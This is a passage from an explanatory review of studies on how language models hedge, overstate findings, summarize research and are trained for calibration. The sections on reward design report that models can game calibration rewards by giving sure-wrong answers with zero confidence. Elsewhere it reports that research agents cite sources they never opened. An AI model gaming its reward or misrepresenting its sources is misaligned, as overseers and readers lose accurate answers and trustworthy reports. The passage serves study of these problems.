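That pattern was still common in 2026. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five models whose weights anyone can download, including Gemma 4 31B and Nemotron 3 Super, 142 factual questions, once in full and once with a crucial detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Unlike most of the 2023 prompts, theirs included no request for expressions of certainty.

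| | Complete question | Detail missing |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for clarification or declined | 2% | 34% |
| Wrong, among answers attempted | 39% | 52% |
| Hedged, among wrong answers | 22% | 27% |

When the detail was missing, the models had to guess which chief the question was about, but they hardly hedged their wrong answers any more than when it was present. Across both versions, 75% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, and unhedged answers 40%. In a randomly chosen pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one would be more hedged about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

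The study probably overstates how rarely the models hedged. Its middle category, which counts as unhedged, includes "likely" and "generally" along with plain statements. The prompt also asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged extra words. The two raters' scores for wording agreed only moderately at first (a kappa of 0.498), but agreed perfectly after they reread the definitions and scored it again.

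Only 2% of these newer models' wrong answers used assertive words such as "definitely", so their overconfidence was almost entirely in plain statements. The assertive words seen in 2023 may have been largely a response to prompts that asked for them.

Even when a model hedges, the hedge may mean something different from one subject to the next. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) measured how often answers with a given phrase, such as "fairly certain", were right. They tested seven models on seven sets of questions, covering school mathematics, medicine, law and other subjects. Liu and Cohan instead compared hedges with models' internal confidence.

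When the researchers used a phrase's accuracy on one set of questions to predict its accuracy on new questions from the same set, the average calibration error was 8 percentage points, compared with 18 points for questions from other sets. The phrases' ranking by accuracy also varied between sets, with an average correlation of only 0.21. A user who learned from medical questions that a model's "fairly certain" was more reliable than its "probably" could not count on that for legal questions.

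The accuracy of answers given with each phrase mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on a set. This would happen if a model used "fairly certain" as a habit of style rather than reserving it for answers that were more likely to be right. Such a habit could come from pretraining or post-training, and the study doesn't show which. More accurate models used their phrases more consistently, which is encouraging, though seven models are a small sample.

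### Guessing rates in fall 2026

Tests of leading models show large differences in how readily they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions on subjects such as health, law and science. For each model, the company calculates

$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}.$$

The company calls this the "hallucination rate". It leaves out questions the model got right, including any it got right by luck, so it is not the share of all answers that are wrong.

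According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the rate in late October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For three of the models, the published scores imply roughly these results per 100 questions:

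| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or not attempted | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |

(The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from its guessing rate and its net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.)

Claude Opus 5.5 got 17 more questions right than Argon but also 15 more wrong. Their net scores, right answers minus wrong ones, differ by only two points. Which model is better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is.

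Other definitions give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave its "hallucination rate" as 4.2% and later as 2%, while Artificial Analysis measured 51% that month on an earlier version of its test. Rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same version of the same test.

### What the spread implies

The models' rates range from 4% to 59%, which suggests that developers' own choices matter a great deal. The companies can all collect the same public web, so much of their training text probably overlaps. If that text were the main influence on how readily models guess, the rates should be fairly similar.

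Rates also change quickly between one company's releases. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, which also answered four percentage points more of the questions correctly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The web can't have changed enough between these releases to explain such drops.

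None of this shows that post-training caused the differences. Developers can also change how they filter the web, how much machine-written text they add, how large the model is and how long it reasons before answering. Artificial Analysis ran the Gemini models at "high" effort and the others at "max", the top setting available for each. A company would have to post-train the same pretrained model in several ways and publish the results to isolate the effect of post-training.

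The web text that all the models share can't explain why they differ, but it could still give all of them a tendency to guess, which some developers then reduce more than others. Argon's low rate shows that such a tendency, if it exists, doesn't have to persist in the finished chatbot.

The test is also a poor measure of hedging. If a model says the capital of Vanuatu is "probably Luganville", when it is Port Vila, the answer counts as wrong with or without "probably". A company could halve its model's guessing rate by training it to decline more questions, without changing the wording of the answers it still gives.

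The test also doesn't measure whether a model overstates scientific evidence, because its questions have known answers. A chatbot may decline to name an obscure capital and still write that wine prevents heart disease, a claim many websites repeat although the evidence is mainly observational. Training a model to decline factual questions it can't answer may do nothing to correct this overstatement.

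## What happens when language models summarize research

When a chatbot overstates a finding from memory, its training text may not have included the hedged version. But when a user pastes in a paper and asks for a summary, the prompt includes the scientists' own wording. If the summary still drops their hedges, the cause must be how the model rewrites text.

### Broad claims in 4,900 summaries

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four of them in wide use in early 2024 and six newer. The models summarized up to 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from more general journals such as *Nature*. Three of the models also summarized 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarized for other experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

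Two coders looked for three ways in which a summary could go beyond its source:

| Change | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From particular people to a whole category | In a 26-week trial, the drug dulaglutide "was superior to placebo" in young people with type 2 diabetes | The drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" premature heartbeats | It "does not significantly increase" them |
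| From description to recommendation | The results support "the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" |

They classed a text as broad if it contained a result about a whole category, a result in the present tense or a recommendation. For all models together, the odds that a summary was broad were twice those for the original abstracts. But the models differed so much that the average says little. All ten summarized the same 100 medical abstracts, of which 20% were broad to begin with:

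| Model | Broad summaries, simple request | Broad summaries, request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |

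Telling models not to "introduce any inaccuracies" made most of them more likely to overgeneralize. The instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet became less likely to make one. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the increase to what happens when people are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation, and they tried only one such instruction.

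The odds of a broad claim were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each next token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one.

The models' summaries of full articles had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim as the experts' summaries did (odds ratio 4.85, confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. However, this comparison covered only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts. The experts were also writing for other experts, and a university press officer might have made more broad claims than they did.

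Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to generalize more. The table supports this for LLaMA, but less clearly for OpenAI's models, since ChatGPT-4.5 had a lower rate than GPT-4 Turbo. Claude's rate doubled from version 2 to 3.7, although the difference between Claude 3.7's summaries and the abstracts was not quite statistically significant.

### Broad is not the same as unhedged

These percentages don't measure how often a model dropped a hedge. The summary of the coffee study opens with "The results suggest that", so it added a hedge while switching to the present tense. Peters and Chin-Yee note that many of the broad claims still contained words such as "suggests" or "may".

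Peters and Chin-Yee's coding can also miss a more important change, a rise in the strength of a claim. According to one abstract, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes in women who had had diabetes during pregnancy. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy choice "significantly lowers the risk". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the claim also rose from level 3 to level 7 on the seven-level scale of claim strength. They count it the same as DeepSeek's summary of another abstract, which changed only "was associated" to "is associated" and left the claim at level 3.

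Of the 200 original abstracts, 54% already contained a broad claim, including 88 of the 100 from general journals but only 20 of the 100 medical ones. Models had little room to exceed the rate in the general journals, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, where authors conventionally report results in the past tense. A summary that doesn't follow this convention will seem careless even if it keeps every "may".

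The researchers also did not judge whether the broad claims were justified. Doctors read trials to learn about patients who were not in them, so some generalization is useful in a summary. The dulaglutide summary is more worrying because it adds "safe" and leaves out the 26-week limit, the doses and the comparison with a placebo.

The models are now old, and a follow-up with newer ones asked a different question. In Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, people and two chatbots chose the best way to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect:

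| Wording | People | ChatGPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "XYZ is an effective treatment" | 6% | 52% | not the first choice |
| "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" | 64% | not the first choice | 56% |

In one explanation, ChatGPT-5 wrote that hedging with "might" can "dilute the message" for readers who are not experts. Both chatbots also rated the plain statements as more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Peters and colleagues used 50 separate chats with each model, which shows how consistent its choices were but not how it would summarize a real paper. DeepSeek's choice suggests that a preference for plain statements is not inherent to language models.

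### Certainty in newer models' rewrites

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested hedging more directly in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They gave five models 397 single-sentence findings from scientific papers, drawn from the collection that Wright and colleagues had matched with news stories. The models had to paraphrase each finding or rewrite it as a sentence for *The New York Times*. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties.

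The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, was checked against 129 people. The people agreed only weakly with one another (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement), which is common for ratings of certainty. The judge's verdicts correlated more closely with the group's average than a typical person's did (0.47 against 0.34).

Certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrases, although a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. It changed more often in the news versions. For that task the researchers also tested larger models, with these results:

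| Model | More certain than the paper | Less certain than the paper |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 49% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |

Models add caution as well as remove it. GPT-5.4 made findings less certain twice as often as it made them more certain, while the Claude and Gemini models increased certainty more often than they reduced it. They often replaced "we find" with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which sound like journalism and don't allow for a hedge such as "may".

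Most of these shifts were small. If only clear differences count, the share of news versions with a change falls to between 4% and 16%. Four of the five models in the main test still had more upward than downward shifts.

Human journalists changed the certainty of 24% of the same findings, according to the same judge, compared with 44% to 75% for the five models. That comparison favors the journalists because the researchers used only pairs in which people had already judged the news sentence to be a close match for the finding, and the models' sentences were not screened this way. The journalists could also explain doubts elsewhere in the story, while the models had only one sentence.

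Shortening explains some of the lost hedges, since rewrites shorter than the original were more likely to sound more certain. But it can't explain all of them, because several models also raised the certainty in about half of the news versions that were within one word of the original's length.

Belem and colleagues also found that temperature 0 made distortion worse in every model they tested, mostly by adding certainty. This contradicts Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to use a low temperature, although Peters and Chin-Yee measured the breadth of claims, while Belem and colleagues measured certainty. A plausible reason for the newer result is that a hedge never appears at temperature 0 if the firmer wording is even slightly more probable.

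They repeated the test with 500 whole abstracts from 2020, which models paraphrased or summarized in one sentence. Certainty changed less often, in 15% to 25% of the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's text, but there were 3 to 11 increases for every decrease. The researchers did not check this version of the test against human judgments, so the ratios are less reliable than the results for single sentences.

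Belem and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that bears on why models strengthen claims. If models did this because the claims often appeared as established facts in their training data, they should most strengthen the claims they endorse when asked directly. The researchers found practically no such relation (a correlation of about −0.1). This is evidence against the idea that models restore particular exaggerations learned from popular science. It is compatible with a more general effect, in which models asked for a news sentence use the wording of news, whatever the finding. Post-training could also favor firmer wording, but the researchers did not compare models before and after it.

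### Doctors' notes and plain language

Hedges in medical records are a matter of immediate consequence, because a doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" and start treatment for "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 clinical documents and asked for either a summary for the next doctor or a version that a patient could understand. They had marked 9,184 phrases in the documents that state how certain a condition is. With no special instructions, the results were:

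| | Summary for a doctor | Version for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions that the model mentioned | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| Of these, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Of these, stated as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |
| Of these, more doubtful than the original | about 2% | 1–2% |

(The ranges cover the three models.)

Patients, who are least able to check, got the less faithful versions. However, about 35% of the marked phrases were firm denials such as "no evidence of", so the table covers more than expressions of doubt. The program that marked the phrases was right only 82% of the time in a sample that two of the researchers checked.

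The models can recognize these distinctions better than they preserve them. When Du and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Flash single phrases and asked how certain each was, it chose the correct level out of five 78% of the time. But when it wrote summaries, it kept the original level for fewer than half of the conditions it mentioned.

Belem and colleagues got a milder result when they had language models rewrite 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports in plain language. Certainty changed in 13% to 27% of the rewrites, less often than in paraphrases of the same sentences. They told the models to preserve all clinical information, which may have helped, and rewriting a single sentence doesn't require cutting anything to save space. One model, Llama 3.3, lowered the certainty of these sentences more often than it raised it.

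When language models summarize speech, they remove a different kind of hedge. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares transcripts of Japanese medical videos with versions shortened by models. The shortened versions had fewer hedges overall, with fewer conversational hedges but slightly more formal ones. Some of the lost hedges were probably ordinary hesitation in speech rather than doubt about medicine, so a count of all hedges would overstate how much caution was lost.

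Accounts of clinical trials may become less accurate when their language is simplified. *FactPICO* (2024) describes this trade-off in plain-language summaries by GPT-4 and two other models of that period, and warns that overgeneralizing or omitting a trial's details can distort its conclusions.

### Reports from many sources

Many users now put their question to a research agent, a model that searches the web by itself and writes a report with citations, instead of pasting in a paper. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, checked whether the conclusions of such reports were stronger than the cited sources supported. For each conclusion, one program collected supporting passages from all the cited documents and another looked for passages that limited or contradicted it. A model then scored the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally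 misleading).

On one set of about 65 research questions, the share of conclusions that scored 3 or more, which the researchers consider materially overstated, was:

| System | Overstated (3 or more) | Severely overstated (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
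| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

One of the worst conclusions was that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that, according to the cited evidence, it only reduces. Other conclusions combined several results that nobody had tested together. Asking which of two approaches was more promising seemed to lead to overstatement, perhaps because a writer who has to pick a winner has a reason to leave out the loser's good results.

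The shares may be too high. When a person independently scored a sample of the conclusions, they agreed with only 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. Singha Roy and colleagues also did not score any reports by human experts, who might do badly on a test that compares each conclusion with everything in the cited documents.

Still, this ranking is informative because it differs so much from the ranking by guessing rate. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rate of overstatement here but a guessing rate of 92% in Artificial Analysis's factual test. A developer can evidently reduce one problem without reducing the other.

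Research agents often cite documents they haven't opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna worked mostly from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters, too short for most caveats. To test whether this explained the overstatement, the researchers gave both models the full text of the documents and turned off web search. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet 5. Unread caveats therefore explain part of the overstatement, but most of it remained.

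### Model-written science on the web

Some of these summaries end up on public websites, where other models may summarize them and developers may collect them as training text. A hedge that one model drops could then be missing from the text that later models are trained on.

The available estimates of how much text language models write are already dated. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that models had written or modified over 25% of corporate press releases on the distribution service Newswire when the share peaked in late 2023. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which covers the same analysis, reports that the share leveled off at around 15% on two other services. The method also flagged 2% to 3% of releases from before ChatGPT, presumably all false alarms. *Estimating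 the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) reviews several studies and puts the share at about 10% for research papers published in 2024.

These figures are a poor measure of how often hedges are lost. Companies' announcements are mostly not about research, and university press offices may use models more or less often than companies do. A scientist who uses a chatbot to correct a paper's grammar may check every claim afterward. Models are far more capable and more widely used now, so current shares are probably higher.

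### Retelling a retelling

Researchers can study one part of the loop by having a model rewrite its own output repeatedly. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate short English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. By the tenth round of one chain through Thai, a news story about a lorry driver whose load of stone slabs fell onto a passing car had become a story about a bus. After 100 rounds, a small car in the story was receiving compensation because a large rock had hit it. The models preserved facts better in chains through French, at low temperatures and with stricter instructions. Simple rephrasing in English also caused drift. Mohamed and colleagues measured facts and similarity of wording but not hedges.

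Belem and colleagues measured certainty over five rounds of paraphrasing. For scientific findings, the shares of more certain and less certain versions changed little after the first round. But sentences from X-ray reports kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain barely changed. In one chain of paraphrases, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

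Why would one chain level off and another continue? The X-ray sentences had about three times as many hedges per 100 words, so there was more to lose. The balance between adding and removing hedges matters too, as a simple model of the loop shows. Suppose that a share $h$ of claims on the web is hedged, and that in each round models rewrite a share $m$ of all claims. They drop an existing hedge with probability $a$ and add a new one to an unhedged claim with probability $b$. The hedged share after the round is

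$$h_{\text{next}} = h(1 - ma) + (1 - h)\,mb.$$

With invented values of 60% for the starting share, 50% for $a$ and 25% for $b$, this gives:

| Claims rewritten per round | Hedged after 1 round | After 5 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| 100% | 40% | 33% | 33% |

Some hedges remain because models add hedges as well as remove them. The share of claims that are hedged settles at $b/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the rate at which models remove hedges and $b$ is the rate at which they add them. The amount of text models rewrite only determines how fast the share gets there. When models rewrite everything, most of the change comes in the first round, as it did in the chains of scientific findings. If models almost never add hedges, the share keeps falling toward zero, which is closer to what happened to the X-ray reports.

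The hedges that replace lost ones may not be attached to the claims that need them. In this calculation, a third of the claims are still hedged at the end, but whether a claim is hedged is unrelated to the evidence for it. The number of hedges on the web could therefore stay the same while the hedges became less informative.

The formula also assumes that $a$ and $b$ never change, but retraining could change them. A model trained on text with fewer hedges might drop more of them. Mohamed and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained repeatedly on synthetic text lost the rarer parts of the original data, so unusual but well-justified hedges might be among the first to be lost. But developers filter the text they collect, and scientists keep writing new papers that are added to it.

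None of the experiments described here trained a model on model-written text. Belem and colleagues fed a model's text back into its prompt, not into its training data, and the estimates of model-written press releases and papers do not measure whether the models altered any hedges. To test the effect of such training, researchers would have to train one model on original findings and another on versions rewritten by a model, have both describe new research, and compare the certainty and claim strength of their descriptions. Developers who already use models to reword training text have the material to do this.

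## Ways to keep the uncertainty, and what they cost

Developers can try to preserve a paper's uncertainty at several points, from choosing the training text to checking the finished summary. The best-tested methods train a model to give the probability that its answer is right. They work fairly well, but that probability is not the same as the strength of the evidence for the answer.

### Choosing the text

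A developer could drop exaggerated news stories, give papers more weight, or label each document with its source. In the experiments described earlier, source labels helped steer what a model wrote, but the researchers did not measure hedging.

Giving papers more weight in training could make a model more or less cautious, depending on the field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compares articles from different journals, using an OpenAI model to judge their wording. In most fields, nearly all articles contained hedges. The share was lower in *Electronics* and in *Fractal and Fractional*, perhaps because mathematical results need fewer hedges. Claims were strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. A developer who added mostly mathematics papers might therefore get a less cautious model.

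Cleaning the text also has a theoretical limit. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified model that learns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from error-free text. If 20% of the facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all the facts wrong after pretraining, even if "I don't know" appears often in the text. The result of a small, little-reported study is similar to a birthday, because a model can't work it out from a pattern. So even a corpus of perfectly hedged papers would probably leave a model with false beliefs about obscure findings, and later training would have to teach it when to withhold an answer.

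### Teaching a model to state its confidence

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method for calibrating whole paragraphs. They judge a model's text by whether readers can use it to assign accurate probabilities. For example, of the diagnoses that doctors give a 60% chance after reading a model's notes, about 60% should be right.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, in two steps. First, they had it write many paragraphs in response to the same request, and another model combined these into one paragraph that stated how confident to be in each claim. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one band as the answer to a music question and 5% gave another, the combined paragraph reflected those shares. They then trained Llama on the combined paragraphs. In the second step, a program standing in for a reader took each new paragraph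 and assigned a probability to each possible answer to a related trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so a paragraph that confidently misled the reader scored very badly.

Readers of the resulting text were much better calibrated than readers of text from versions of Llama 2 trained only to be accurate, and they were right at least as often. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions, which were not part of the training. The hedging also carried over to biographies. The model wrote that it was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland" about the racing car designer Rory Byrne. The doubt was justified, since Byrne was born in South Africa.

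Much of the later work trains models to state their confidence as a number. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model finish its reasoning with an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained one version with a reward for right answers only and another with a reward that also depended on the stated confidence. The training questions required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed.

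| | Accuracy on the trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The second reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On other tests, the model's confidence was still off by about 21 points on average, a large error for anyone deciding whether to trust a medical claim. Rewarding only right answers worsened calibration on those tests.

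A number can be as unreliable as a phrase. In their study of phrases such as "fairly certain", Liu and colleagues also asked models for percentages. These were off by 17 points on average, about as much as the phrases were on unfamiliar sets of questions. So the improvement Damani and colleagues found probably comes from the training, not the use of numbers.

Researchers can also train the hedges directly. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues improved the calibration of a model's hedges in 2025 with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. Most of the 2026 successors still use numerical confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence a model expresses while it is still reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the training to several possible answers at once. This suits medicine, where a doctor may want to know the second most likely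 diagnosis.

### When guessing, hedging or declining pays

The reward used by Damani and colleagues combines a point for a right answer with the Brier score, a measure that dates from weather forecasting in 1950. If $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$1-(1-q)^2 \ \text{ for a right answer and } \ -q^2 \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

Suppose a model can respond in only three ways. It can state its answer flatly, which counts as 100% confidence, add "probably", which counts as 70%, or write "I don't know", which counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence and scores 0. (The percentages are invented.) If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, a flat statement scores $2p - 1$ on average and "probably" scores $1.4p - 0.49$.

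| Chance of being right | Flat statement | "Probably" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | **0.90** | 0.84 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 | **0.35** | 0 |
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.21 | **0** |

(The best choice in each row is in bold.)

The flat statement scores highest above 85%, "probably" between 35% and 85%, and "I don't know" below 35%. A reward given only for right answers has no such cutoffs. Like the tests described earlier, it always favors guessing over declining to answer, and, as *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out, it does nothing to discourage confident errors.

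The cutoffs depend on which phrases the model can use. If it could also write "there is a small chance that", counted as 20%, this would score 0.04 in the last row and beat declining to answer. If it could state any percentage, it would always do best by stating the true chance $p$, which scores $p^2$ on average. That is never less than 0, so a guess labeled with its true chance would never do worse on average than "I don't know". Because $p^2$ grows with $p$, finding a more likely answer would still raise the model's score.

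Doubling the Brier penalty upsets this balance, because an honest answer then earns $2p^2 - p$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. The model can do better on hard questions by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0, which earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that this happens in practice. On one set of questions, doubling the penalty cut a small model's accuracy from 63% to 53% on the easy ones and from 20% to 10% on the hard ones. With the Brier penalty alone, and no point for a right answer, accuracy fell to almost zero. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being useful if it answers "Unknown" with confidence 0 every time.

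Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that penalize slight overconfidence more than slight underconfidence, or the reverse, and the trained models mostly erred in the intended direction. This could be useful in medicine, where a confident mistake may do more harm than needless doubt. On one set of math problems, however, accuracy on the easy questions was only 33% with the most cautious reward, compared with 53% with a reward based only on correctness. On the other sets, the most cautious reward lowered accuracy by at most about three percentage points at any level of difficulty.

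Developers can also tell the model what a mistake costs. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one gains one, guessing pays only when the model is more than 75% sure. In general, to make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above $t$, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$. Kalai and colleagues added such rules to 4,326 factual questions and tested four leading models from late 2025. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. For GPT-5, the average scores were:

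| Scoring | One answer | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty, rule not stated | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| One point off per error, rule not stated | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| One point off per error, rule stated | 0.18 | 0.30 |

A developer who looked only at the first row would reject the safeguard, although it greatly reduced the number of errors. Stating the rule helped even without the safeguard, but when the penalty for an error was three or nine points, all four models still scored below zero without it. They would have scored higher by declining every question.

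The safeguard takes more computing, since each question needs two answers and a comparison. Stated penalties also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how bad a mistake would be. The scoring gives no credit for hedged answers such as "I would guess", and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that it would have to be adapted to do so.

### Going back to the paper

Rewards affect how a model reports what it remembers about a study, but it may have learned about the study from an exaggerated news story. In that case, it may do better to retrieve the paper and answer from that. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave research agents the full text of their sources, the share of overstated conclusions fell by 6 to 10 percentage points, but most of the overstatement remained.

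Cochrane, an international organization, publishes systematic reviews, in which experts gather the studies on a medical question and judge what they show together. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) turned conclusions from 100 of these reviews into 284 questions, such as whether closing a hole in the heart prevents strokes better than drugs do. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion and a choice of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

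The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62% of the time. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", because they tended to choose a more definite answer that looked plausible. Even when a second prompt had them describe each study's design and population and grade its evidence before answering, they still accepted weak results too readily. Extra training on medical text didn't help either.

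DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on studies without evaluating them critically. But the method produces part of the gap, because the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to decide which studies agreed, and if it misread a study on its own, it would probably misread it again alongside the others.

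The comparison with experts is also somewhat unfair. The models had the full text of only 114 of the 329 studies and only abstracts for the rest, whereas Cochrane's reviewers normally read the full papers. The researchers did not check how well doctors would do with the same material. The models are now old, and newer ones may be more skeptical. Still, the result fits the findings on summaries, which also showed that a model can be given the scientists' own words and state a firmer conclusion than they did.

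### Checking the summary against its source

The last chance to restore a lost qualification is after the model has written its summary. A checking program would have to match each claim in the summary to the right passage in the paper, then compare certainty and claim strength separately, because a sentence can gain a hedge and still make a stronger claim.

Researchers have built most of the parts needed to check whether a summary keeps a paper's uncertainty. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses several models to score how certain a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, based only on its wording and not on background knowledge of the subject. Combining the scores reduces the effect of any one model's quirks. A developer could score a sentence from a paper and its counterpart in a summary this way, then flag large differences.

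Claim strength is harder for a program to check. The programs that Li, Zhang and Yu trained in 2017 most often confused correlational claims with causal ones, which is the mistake a checker needs to catch. Current language models are surely better at this, but they still raise false alarms, as the one that scored the research agents' conclusions did. If a program softened every sentence it flagged, it could weaken many that were accurate.

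None of these studies tested a complete system that finds overstated claims and rewrites them. A simpler option is to print the paper's own sentence next to the summary's. This would take more space and help only readers who compare the two.

### Right answers and good evidence

Calibration training needs an answer key. Suppose the key marks "moderate drinking prevents heart disease" as correct because its writers relied on popular articles. A model that gives this answer with 95% confidence, and matches the key on 95% of such questions, is perfectly calibrated against the key but still misleads anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is.

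A more accurate key would fix that example, but it couldn't cover unsettled questions. Even when the answer is known, whether a claim is true is separate from how strong the evidence for it is. Doctors have abandoned treatments that once seemed well supported after a randomized trial found that they did not work, and a claim that rests on one small study can turn out to be true.

Medicine has formal grades for the certainty of evidence that could serve as a better standard. The best-known system, GRADE, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Polzak and colleagues found that the models they tested agreed with Cochrane reviewers' conclusions less often when the reviewers had rated the evidence as less certain, which is when readers most need a warning.

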